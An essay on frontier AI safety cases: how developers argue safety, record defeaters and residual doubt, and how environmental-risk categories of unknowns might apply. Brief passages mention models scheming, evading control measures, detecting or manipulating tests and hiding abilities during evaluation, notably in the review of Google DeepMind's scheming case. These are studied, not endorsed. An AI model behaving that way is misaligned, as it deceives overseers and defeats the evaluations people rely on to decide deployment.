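# Classifying the unknowns in AI safety cases with categories from environmental risk assessment

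## What a safety case is and why its unknowns matter

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun writing them too. Every safety case leaves some things unknown, and AI safety cases leave many. Since the 1980s, researchers in environmental and technology assessment have worked to distinguish different kinds of unknowns, which they call risk, uncertainty, ambiguity, ignorance and indeterminacy. These categories may help people who write AI safety cases to state what they do not know, although no published trial has tested this.

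### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a company wants to put a small chat model on a shop's website to answer customers' questions. One danger is that a visitor might use the model to help break into a computer network. The company's claim is that the model cannot give a novice any useful help with this. Its evidence is a set of practice break-ins in which testers worked with the model and made no progress. The argument connecting the two is that the practice networks had weaker defences than real ones and the testers had more skill and patience than a novice, so if the model was no use to them, it will be no use to a novice.

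Without the argument, a reader has a test result and a conclusion but can't judge whether the result supports the conclusion. Some authors leave the argument out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a published AI framework that goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

A full case also needs a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, and an objective that defines "safe enough". In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch both for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. Under their objective, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope covers a year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (the software that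 gives a model tools and memory), and a certain amount of further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new case. They offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not suggest that such a case would be sound.

They also stress that the burden of proof is on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until its developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe. The case has to be about outcomes, so a list of tests run or standards followed is not enough.

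The shop's case is an inability argument, which is the claim that a model cannot do the harm even if it tries or someone wants it to. Developers of a model that can do the harm need a different argument. They can try to show that safeguards will stop the harm, or that the model will not use its ability in that way.

Anyone who reads the shop's case closely will find reasons to doubt it. The testers may have written poor prompts, or a visitor may connect the model to hacking tools that the testers never gave it. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. The company can address the doubt about prompts by running the tests again with better ones. A doubt that remains when the case is finished, and that someone has assessed and accepted, is called a residual doubt. Engineers have several methods for recording defeaters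 and residual doubts.

### Where the practice comes from

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The change was part of a move away from requiring operators to follow set rules. Instead, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and has to show that the chosen means work. The reasoning was that operators know their systems best and that detailed rules fall behind in a fast-changing industry.

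Other British industries later adopted safety cases after disasters of their own. The railways did so after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, and the offshore oil and gas industry did after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. High-rise housing was the most recent to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. Aviation, defence and developers of self-driving cars also use safety cases.

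There is little evidence that safety cases make anything safer. Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted them because the idea looks sensible, and critics have long complained about the lack of good data on results. Practitioners mostly believe that safety cases work. But the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan drew attention to a known failure, in which the case becomes paperwork that people complete to confirm what they have already decided.

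### Who uses safety cases for AI at the end of 2026

Google DeepMind has the clearest rule. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version of 17 April) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One such level is substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks. When a model reaches a level, the company writes a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before external deployment. For models that can greatly speed up or automate AI research, the same requirements apply to high-risk use inside the company, an extension announced the previous September (Google DeepMind, 2025). The rule does not cover further development of the model.

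For a model at one of the lower Tracked Capability Levels, Google DeepMind requires an assessment of residual risk but no safety case. It considers a model below every level acceptable because such a model should lack the abilities that serious harm requires. This is an inability argument, and it depends entirely on the tests that placed the model below those levels.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, moves the question earlier, to the training run. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines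 for AI training"), by the journalist Bu Shuqing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem that could invalidate the case turns up, such as a security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

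OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers models from research to release. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Once staff use a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After public release, the company adds protections against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic and systemic risks under Californian and EU law.

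Anthropic publishes something looser than a safety case. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models publicly available at the time and some that only staff use, so a launch does not require a new report. A significantly more capable model does trigger a separate analysis. Each report describes the threats considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. Outside review is required only in some circumstances, chiefly when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information.

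The larger difference is that a safety case fails if the developer cannot show that the risk is acceptable, whereas in a Risk Report Anthropic can acknowledge a significant risk and explain why it believes the benefits justify it. The policy recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety at certain levels of capability, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Its original policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

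Governments have so far done more to research AI safety cases than to require them. In 2024, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a programme to write "sketches" of safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, because it believed nobody could yet write full ones.

### Why AI cases leave more unknown than a reactor's

AI researchers don't have a theory mature enough to predict how models will behave in untested conditions, whereas a reactor's designers can calculate how heat and neutrons will behave in conditions they have never produced. AISI warned that anyone who writes a safety case for advanced models has to assume the results of experiments nobody has run. Researchers also disagree about basic questions, including whether a sufficiently capable model would try to subvert the measures that keep it under control.

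Operating history is also short. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets an objective of a yearly risk below one in ten million, which a clean record alone can't realistically establish. If a system runs for *n* years without a disaster, and the yearly risk is constant, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 3/*n* per year. Showing that it is below one in ten million would therefore take about 30 million years without a disaster. Reactors have no such record either, but engineers can estimate their risk from the measured failure rates of pumps and valves and the known ways those failures combine. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model.

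Models change, and so does the way people use them. Users find better prompts and attach new tools after release, which is why the imaginary case above has an expiry condition. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment when a new version has become more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier justification, so somebody has to judge each time whether the old evidence still applies. According to Anthropic's policy, models may also increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them, a difficulty with no parallel in older industries such as nuclear power.

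Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have made matters worse by writing their safety cases too late. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions its makers took throughout its development, and test flights are only one step. In much of the literature on AI safety cases, by contrast, the system counts as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at deployment. They want the case to run from the first design decisions until the system goes out of service. They are criticizing published sketches and proposals, many of which do rest on a failure to find problems. OpenAI's later guidelines on training partly address this criticism.

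### Four meanings of "we have not seen this"

Suppose the shop's safety case contains the sentence "We have not seen the model help anyone trick an employee out of a password." Any of four histories could lie behind it:

- Skilled testers tried to get this help in many ways, with plenty of time and good tools, and the model never gave any. They tested for the behaviour and it was absent.
- Testers tried, but they tested badly. They typed a few blunt requests in English and stopped at the first refusal, where a determined visitor would have carried on.
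- Nobody imagined it. The team thought of break-ins as a technical matter, so every practice task was about software, and an author added the sentence only when a reviewer asked about passwords.
- Somebody imagined it and nobody looked. A member of the team proposed the test, and the team dropped it because it was slow, or because a bad result would have delayed the launch.

The sentence is true in all four, but only thorough testing gives it much weight, and even then only for conditions like those of the tests. AISI makes the general point that a failure to find problems deserves trust only if there is a separate argument that the search was reliable, for example that the people attacking the system were capable and had good reason to try hard.

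How the gap arose also affects what a reader should ask for next. If the team tested for the behaviour badly, the reader should ask for a better test. If nobody imagined the behaviour, a better version of the same test will not help much, since the team may have missed other things too. The reader should then ask for people with different experience to look for dangers, and for monitoring after release that does not depend on a list drawn up in advance. If the team dropped the test, the reader needs to know who decided that and why.

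The same ambiguity can arise in real assessments. Google DeepMind's framework concentrates on four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). The company says it keeps looking for others. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, its first under the new policy, also focuses on a few especially prominent catastrophic risks. Both choices are reasonable, since no team can test for everything. But if either company reports no sign of some danger outside its chosen areas, a reader cannot tell from that statement alone whether anyone considered the danger or looked for it.

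## How AI safety cases record doubt today

A reader can tell apart the four histories behind "We have not seen this" only if the safety case records what its writers doubted and how they investigated those doubts. Safety engineers already have methods for recording doubt, and researchers have begun to try them on AI. Any new way of classifying unknowns has to add something to these methods.

### Assurance deficits

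An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that limits confidence in a claim. In the shop's case, one deficit is that the company does not know which hacking tools visitors will connect to the model. The company works out which claims depend on the missing knowledge and how much an unfavorable answer would weaken them. It can then run more tests, narrow the claim to visitors who use only the chat window, or explain why the claim is acceptable despite the gap.

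Deficits and defeaters overlap, but only a defeater can be something the company already knows, such as the fact that its testers gave up after a day.

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd argue that such gaps in systems that learn from data come from the complexity of the model and its task, such as recognising pedestrians in any street and any weather. They look for the resulting weaknesses in the context an argument assumes, in its evidence, and in the inference from evidence to claim.

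The British safety consultancy Adelard worked on the same problem for autonomous vehicles and similar machines. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) observe that all safety engineers question their own arguments but often leave their doubts implicit. The team dealt with some flaws of reasoning by building the argument more strictly, and ran workshops to find other doubts and record them as defeaters.

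### Eliminative argumentation

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein pointed out that engineers had no agreed way to explain how much confidence a case deserves. They proposed that confidence in a claim should grow as people find and remove reasons to doubt it. On this view, another hundred practice break-ins of the same kind would add little confidence in the shop's case, because they would not remove the remaining doubts.

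Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". Eliminative argumentation, the method that grew out of this idea, sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false. A visitor to the shop's website might get useful help with tricking an employee, even if the model is no use for attacking software.
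- An undermining defeater is a reason why the evidence may be wrong. The testers may have written poor prompts.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is right. The testers may have found the model useless only because they already knew everything it could tell them, in which case a novice could still benefit.

The company offers evidence against each defeater, then looks for reasons to doubt that evidence, and continues down the branch until no doubts remain. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists the formal parts of such an argument, including "terminators" that close a branch. For example, the terminator "Is OK" marks an inference that cannot fail because its premise and conclusion mean the same thing.

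Goodenough and his colleagues also proposed a score, called a Baconian probability, that pairs the number of resolved defeaters with the total number found. A case with ten defeaters, eight of them resolved, scores 8|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that they did not define how much confidence should rise with each resolved defeater. The two unresolved defeaters could be trivial or fatal. The score can also favor a less thorough search, because a team that finds two defeaters and resolves both gets 2|2, which looks better than the 18|20 of a team that searched much harder.

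### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) combines the search for defeaters with stricter rules for the argument itself. It requires a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some residual doubt always remains, but the people responsible must have examined it and made a conscious decision about it.

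In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. They judge a safety case by the argument for its claim, the argument against it, and the residual doubts.

In the positive case, each step of reasoning should be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with part of an imaginary case about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company shuts the system down within one more day. These add up to seven days only if nobody loses time between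 the steps. The case therefore needs a separate "side-claim" that no time is lost, which gives a reviewer a specific sentence to challenge.

When a safety case's authors cannot yet make a step deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported side-claim that something is missing, as a constant reminder of the gap.

#### Weighing the evidence

Evidence has to do more than agree with a claim. It should also be less likely to turn up if the claim is false. Statisticians and philosophers have devised several confirmation measures to express this, and Bloomfield and Rushby single out one by Kemeny and Oppenheim. For a claim *c* and evidence *e*, it is:

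(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The measure is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

The shop's practice break-ins can serve as an example, with invented numbers. If the model cannot help, the testers have a 0.95 probability of making no progress. If it can help, skilled testers will probably discover this, so their probability of making no progress is only 0.1. The measure is then about 0.8. Careless testers might have a 0.6 probability of making no progress even with a model that can help, which would lower the measure to about 0.2.

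The probability of the claim after the test would not show this difference. A manager who was already 90% sure the model was harmless should be about 93% sure after the careless test, which is a high figure even though the test added almost nothing.

Further evidence adds most when it is of a different kind from the earlier evidence. More precisely, it should be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but expected if we also assume the claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating this. They recommend rough judgements such as low, medium and high, and think the main benefit comes from having to ask how the evidence would look if the claim were false.

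#### Attacking the case and accepting what remains

Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer and say that someone must also act as prosecutor by making the negative case. The team first holds sessions to find weaknesses in its own argument, then colleagues who did not write the case challenge it, followed by outsiders. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a "countercase", a complete argument that the system is unsafe. Until an objection to a claim (a "defeater") is resolved, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, up to the top-level claim of the case.

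Assurance 2.0 sorts the remaining doubts into three kinds, which concern the evidence, gaps in the logic, and logically valid steps that do not suit the context of use. Barrett and colleagues propose adding contextual doubts, which come from outside circumstances that the developer cannot control. Bloomfield and Rushby also separate chance in the world (aleatory uncertainty) from gaps in what people know about it (epistemic uncertainty). Uncertainty about how many heads will come up in 100 tosses of a fair coin is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether an unfamiliar coin is fair is epistemic. In a safety case based on random testing, Bloomfield and Rushby put the role of chance in the test results in one branch and doubts about the test procedure in another.

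Someone must then assess and accept the risk from each residual doubt. Barrett and colleagues had difficulty with this step. Developers cannot test a model for types of attack that nobody has invented, so the imaginary case relies on monitoring to catch them after release. If a doubt remains about the monitoring, the company must estimate how likely the missed attacks are and how much harm they would do before accepting the risk, even though it cannot describe the attacks. Assurance 2.0 offers no method for this, and Barrett and colleagues could only suggest putting more effort into resilience.

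### Putting a number on confidence

Executives who have to approve a launch often want a single figure. The usual method is to estimate a probability for each claim that rests directly on evidence, then combine the estimates step by step up to the main claim.

Assurance 2.0 offers two simple ways to combine the probabilities of separate claims. The first multiplies them, which is correct if the claims are independent. The second adds up the doubts (one minus each probability) and subtracts the total from one, which gives a minimum confidence that holds however the claims are related. Barrett and colleagues tried both on the seven-day claim, which has seven parts once the side-claims are included. With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main parts, and others for the side-claims, multiplication gave a confidence of 20%. The doubts added up to more than one, so the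 guaranteed minimum was zero.

They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven parts are equally strong, each needs a probability of about 99.3%, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer, because a total doubt of 5% leaves about 0.7% for each part. Few claims about what a company's staff will do in an emergency deserve 99.3% confidence, and these seven parts are only a small fraction of a complete case. A more thorough case also ends up with lower total confidence, because every additional claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to correct for this by hand, but the correction is a matter of judgement.

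The best-known criticism of numerical methods comes from Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the pair examined 12 proposals. Five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another), and five used Dempster-Shafer theory (which treats a lack of evidence separately from disbelief) or something similar. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the inventors' own examples and got implausible results from every proposal. They concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. The inventors had usually illustrated their methods with examples rather than testing them in experiments or against historical cases.

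Practitioners are sceptical of numerical methods too. Of the 19 interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had a negative view of them and only one had a positive view.

Another problem is how to obtain the initial probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing human experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst and revising its estimate after seeing the others'. They asked the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters to a cyberattack case held. Seven received estimates between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that the model might scheme its way around further training, received 19%. Ten repeated runs gave similar figures, so the method is reproducible, but agreement among copies of one model doesn't show that their estimates are accurate.

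In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a newer method and show that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They still judge a case mainly by its logic and by how well it survives challenge. They recommend using numbers in a supporting role, to compare costs and levels of confidence or to check whether one part of an argument is much weaker than the rest.

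### A review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Most of these examples are imaginary, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case that a developer had published. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

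The argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of its situation) and the stealth of a top human expert. Google DeepMind supported this with published research and its own threat analysis. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as shown by tests on tasks that stand in for them. If both branches hold, the model cannot cause severe harm in this way.

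Six people reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that nobody would just follow the others. Two of them then checked every step of the logic, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. The team also mapped ways a model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three countercases.

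The reviewers rated the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They considered how well the tasks represented the ability in question, how clearly the model had failed them, and how far the results would transfer to real use. They found "moderate" support for the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern. The safety case depends on the deployment claims, which received the weaker ratings.

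They published no numbers for these ratings because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and many of the test results overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence valued having to examine it from several angles but did not find the ratings directly useful.

Google DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own case. It called them important but said the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable, but they found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why anyone should accept them. Under Assurance 2.0 this leaves the case incomplete, so the reviewers did not assess overall confidence. They also raised many doubts of their own, including some about human oversight and whether the model had hidden its abilities during tests.

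The reviewers held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or written it as exploratory research. They also deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe. Bloomfield helped to invent Assurance 2.0, and no second team reviewed the same case by another method, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the method and how much from six capable people reading carefully. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for being unusually open about its argument, and that openness made the criticism about defeaters possible.

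The reviewers' scale also has no place to record whether better tests could close the gap between "moderate" and "weak", or whether no test of this kind could ever be enough. The reviewers lean towards the second view for decisions with such high stakes, and argue for it in a countercase.

### Recording what the decision-maker does not understand

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues returned to the subject in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worry that companies now work so fast, and use so much AI-written material, that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system. They want the person who approves a deployment to sign a statement of what they do and do not understand.

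The statement includes a "residual-incomprehension register", which records how well the decision-maker understands each item (not at all, only its role in the case, partly or fully) and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If an executive doesn't know how a test works internally but needs only its result, the register records this and no action is needed. If the executive only partly understands an assumption on which the whole decision depends, someone has to resolve the problem, or the executive has to give a good reason for trusting another person's understanding. Otherwise the executive should not decide.

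The question about dependence is useful because it separates harmless gaps from serious ones. But the register covers only what one person doesn't understand. Two entries could receive the same two answers even though a fellow engineer might resolve one in five minutes and nobody might know enough to resolve the other.

The paper's four "regimes" of epistemic access come closer to a classification of unknowns. Epistemic access means how far anyone can check a claim in time to inform the decision.

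| Regime | Available evidence | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system exists and engineers can test it directly | Measurements, tests and operating experience of the system itself | The answer, within a stated tolerance |
| 2. The system exists but nobody can test it exhaustively | Direct evidence within the tested conditions, and experience with similar systems | Part of the answer |
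| 3. The system does not exist yet but is of a known kind | Earlier systems, components and established theory | Whether the argument is reasonable given theory and precedent |
| 4. Nothing like the system has ever existed | Analogy, history and contested theory | The quality of the reasoning and of the process that led to agreement |

The paper recommends identifying the regime at the outset. In the first two regimes, a team should put most of its effort into testing and into finding where its simplifications fail. In the other two, it should examine the simplifications themselves, since most of the argument depends on them. It should also look for decisions that would make the system testable, such as deploying it gradually.

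These regimes already sort doubts by how far anyone can check them, which is much of what a new classification would be meant to do, but they apply to whole systems. Every doubt about the shop's chat model would fall into the second regime, even though the company could settle the doubt about poor prompts in an afternoon and can only guess which tools visitors will connect next year. The regimes also don't record why something is unknown, in particular whether anyone tried to find out.

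The approach has had only a small trial so far. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the roles of experts and decision-makers at an imaginary robotics company, and separately sketched how the method would apply to the argument that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not run them.

### The argument that defeaters are enough

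A safety engineer might reasonably object to another classification when so many methods are already available. A decision-maker needs to know whether any remaining doubt could change the decision. A doubt belongs in the safety case only if it bears on a claim, and the authors can then record it as a defeater at the exact point in the argument that it threatens. They must then refute it, change the system or the claim, or get someone to accept it openly, whether the doubt is called "ignorance" or "ambiguity".

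Defeaters can also express every kind of unknown. A fear that nobody has thought of some danger can be written as a challenge to the side-claim that the list of dangers is complete, and a disagreement about what counts as severe harm as a challenge to the wording of the main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby were unsure whether they had found every doubt about a statistical model, so they added a claim called "other doubts" and treated that step as inductive. The checklist for cyberattack cases by Barrett, Fox and colleagues already prompts authors to consider unknown unknowns, unclear terms and unpredictable user behaviour.

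The April review supports this position, since six people found serious problems in four person-months without any special vocabulary for unknowns. Learning new categories, sorting doubts into them and arguing over borderline cases also takes time that people could spend resolving the doubts. A longer form may encourage the kind of box-filling that the Nimrod review criticised.

Much of this is convincing, and it is a good reason to build any new classification on defeaters. But it relies on people being able to deal with every doubt in the same way, and they can't at the last step, when they decide which doubts to accept. If the shop's company accepts a doubt about its prompts, it can estimate the risk by running a small sample of better ones, but it has no way to estimate the risk of an attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett, Fox and colleagues got stuck on this same problem. An executive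 who signs for both as "residual doubts" may not notice that only the first can be estimated.

Indefeasibility also depends on how well people searched for doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a case stops being indefeasible when there may be doubts that the people who wrote it do not know about. This is always possible for a frontier AI model. An entry for "other doubts" records the possibility, but it does not help anyone choose among monitoring, more tests and a wider group of reviewers.

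### What a plain list of defeaters omits

Suppose the shop's safety case contains the entry "Unless visitors connect the model to hacking tools." A reader would want to know who raised the doubt and what they knew about hacking, which version of the model they had in mind, how serious the problem would be, what the company did about it, and what would make the company look at it again.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers to find what such records usually lack. Some published defeaters were as vague as "Unless it doesn't work." From the survey and their own experience, they drew up 16 criteria for a good record. These cover where the doubt came from, who examined it and with what expertise, why the team took it seriously or dismissed it, what assumptions lie behind it, how well the remedy works, and what risk remains. They also want teams to keep the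 objections and replies, including rejected ones, because a reviewer can learn as much from a dismissed doubt as from an accepted one.

They turned the criteria into a one-page card for each defeater. One card covers a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument was based on the assumption that more sensors would make detection more reliable. The card records three points missing from the original one-line defeater: combining badly calibrated sensors can make errors worse, the remedy is not available on all aircraft, and the drone may still miss an intruder.

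The cards would answer most of the questions about the shop's entry. They also have a field for the type of defeater, such as logical, evidence-based or contextual, and one for its status, such as open, mitigated or residual. They have no field for whether anyone could find out the answer, whether the possible outcomes are known, or whether someone decided not to look. Disagreement between reviewers is mentioned under "limitations". Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the cards on two systems and published 12 more as examples, but left studies with real users for future work.

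They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out doubts, misclassify them or select minor ones to make a case look stronger than it is. Possible remedies include formal tests of completeness, automated searches through logs and past failures, and outside assessment. The cards alone cannot prevent it, because someone has to fill them in. There will be no card for a danger that nobody imagined, and probably none for a test that a manager cancelled, so a reader of the file cannot tell these two omissions apart.

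## Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity, ignorance and indeterminacy

Economists, and later researchers in environmental policy, have worked for a century on the distinctions that defeater cards leave out. The two classifications that matter most for safety cases are by Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, and Andy Stirling, who studies science policy. Both start from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921.

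### Knight's distinction

Knight wrote *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) to explain why businesses make profits. He pointed out that champagne producers cannot tell which bottles will burst, but because the proportion is nearly constant, they can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like wages, and include it in the price. Fire insurers do the same for buildings by pooling many owners. If every unknown in business were like this, competition would leave no profit, so Knight attributed profit to the unknowns that nobody can turn into a fixed cost.

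Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability:

- People can calculate it in advance, as with a perfect die, which has a one in six chance of landing on any face.
- They can count past cases. Nobody can calculate from first principles how many buildings will burn down next year, but insurers have records.
- Where they can do neither, they can only estimate. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory has no large set of similar decisions to count.

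Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot.

People who face uncertainty still use probabilities. The manufacturer makes an estimate, judges how far to trust it, and acts on both. Knight also admitted that there is no sharp line between counting and estimating. No two buildings are exactly alike, so even an insurer has to use judgement, and almost every decision can be compared with others. He still thought the difference was of the greatest practical importance.

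### Wynne's four kinds

Both of Knight's categories assume that people know what might happen. Wynne (1992), in *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, added ignorance and indeterminacy, which makes four kinds. Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, restated them roughly as follows:

- Risk: people know the possible effects and their probabilities.
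- Uncertainty: people may know the possible effects but do not know the probabilities.
- Ignorance: people do not know some of the important effects, so they cannot even ask the right questions.
- Indeterminacy: events are too complex for anyone to control or predict fully, and experts forget that their knowledge holds only under certain conditions. Many of those conditions concern how people and institutions will behave.

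Ignorance is what Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made famous in 2002 as "unknown unknowns". According to Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), engineers already knew the idea in the 1950s.

Wynne gives an example of how hard it can be to discuss ignorance with experts. At a public meeting in London in 2001, a British government commission on biotechnology questioned the chair of the committee that advised ministers on releasing genetically modified (GM) organisms. The commission asked whether people could reasonably worry about unknown unknowns in GM plants. The chair asked which unknowns they meant. The commission replied that nobody could specify them in advance, and suggested that the committee add a warning to its advice. The chair refused, saying that scientists could not work from "imaginings from some fevered brow". The chair had a point, since nobody can test for an unspecified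 danger, but the commission only wanted ministers to know that the advice was limited to the dangers the committee had considered.

Wynne calls the four kinds "incommensurate dimensions" and rejects the idea that they are steps on a scale, with research turning ignorance into uncertainty and then into risk. He complains that when officials do admit to scientific uncertainty, they assume that more research of the same type will soon give them control. He had argued in 1992 that the conditions lie on top of one another, and that how much each one matters depends on how much people have staked on the knowledge being right. A calculation can be sound on its own terms and still rest on an assumption that nobody has noticed. Better data may then make people more confident without exposing the assumption, and that confidence may lead them to take larger decisions.

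One of Wynne's cases shows several kinds of unknown at once. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* examines how sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, responded to scientific advice after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Rain had washed radioactive caesium onto their hills. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* records that on 13 May the agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, 50% above the official limit. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. Together with similar measures in Scotland, the restrictions affected more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the British flock.

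The ministry's scientists expected the caesium to disappear from the grass quickly, as it does on clay soils, which bind it. Much of the Cumbrian upland is acid peat, where caesium stays available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it. Some restrictions lasted until 2012.

The ministry could measure the caesium in a lamb and compare it with a limit, but how fast the level would fall was uncertain. The forecasters did not know that the soil would make such a difference, which is a case of ignorance. The amount of caesium that reached people's plates was indeterminate, because it also depended on where farmers grazed their flocks and when they sold them. Testing more lambs in June would have given a better figure for June, but it would not have corrected the assumption about soil. Sorting the unknowns this way is much easier years later than it would have been at the time, when the forecasters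 had no reason to classify soil as any kind of unknown.

### Stirling's matrix

Wynne credits Andy Stirling with improving the scheme in the 1990s. Stirling set out a later version in *Keep it complex* (2010), a short article for scientists who advise governments. This version has four cells, defined by whether knowledge of the likelihoods is problematic and whether knowledge of the possible outcomes is problematic.

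| Condition | Likelihoods | Outcomes | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Not problematic | Not problematic | Conventional risk assessment, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its size |
| Uncertainty | Problematic | Not problematic | Ranges, scenarios, tests of how far the answer depends on each assumption, rules such as minimising regret |
| Ambiguity | Not problematic | Problematic | Multicriteria mapping, scenario workshops and other methods that lay out competing views |
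| Ignorance | Problematic | Problematic | Choices that people can reverse, flexible institutions, several different approaches at once |

Stirling accepts that risk assessment works well for general road-safety statistics and familiar diseases, but objects to experts using it everywhere. For policy, the main difference is that the other methods discourage a single definitive answer.

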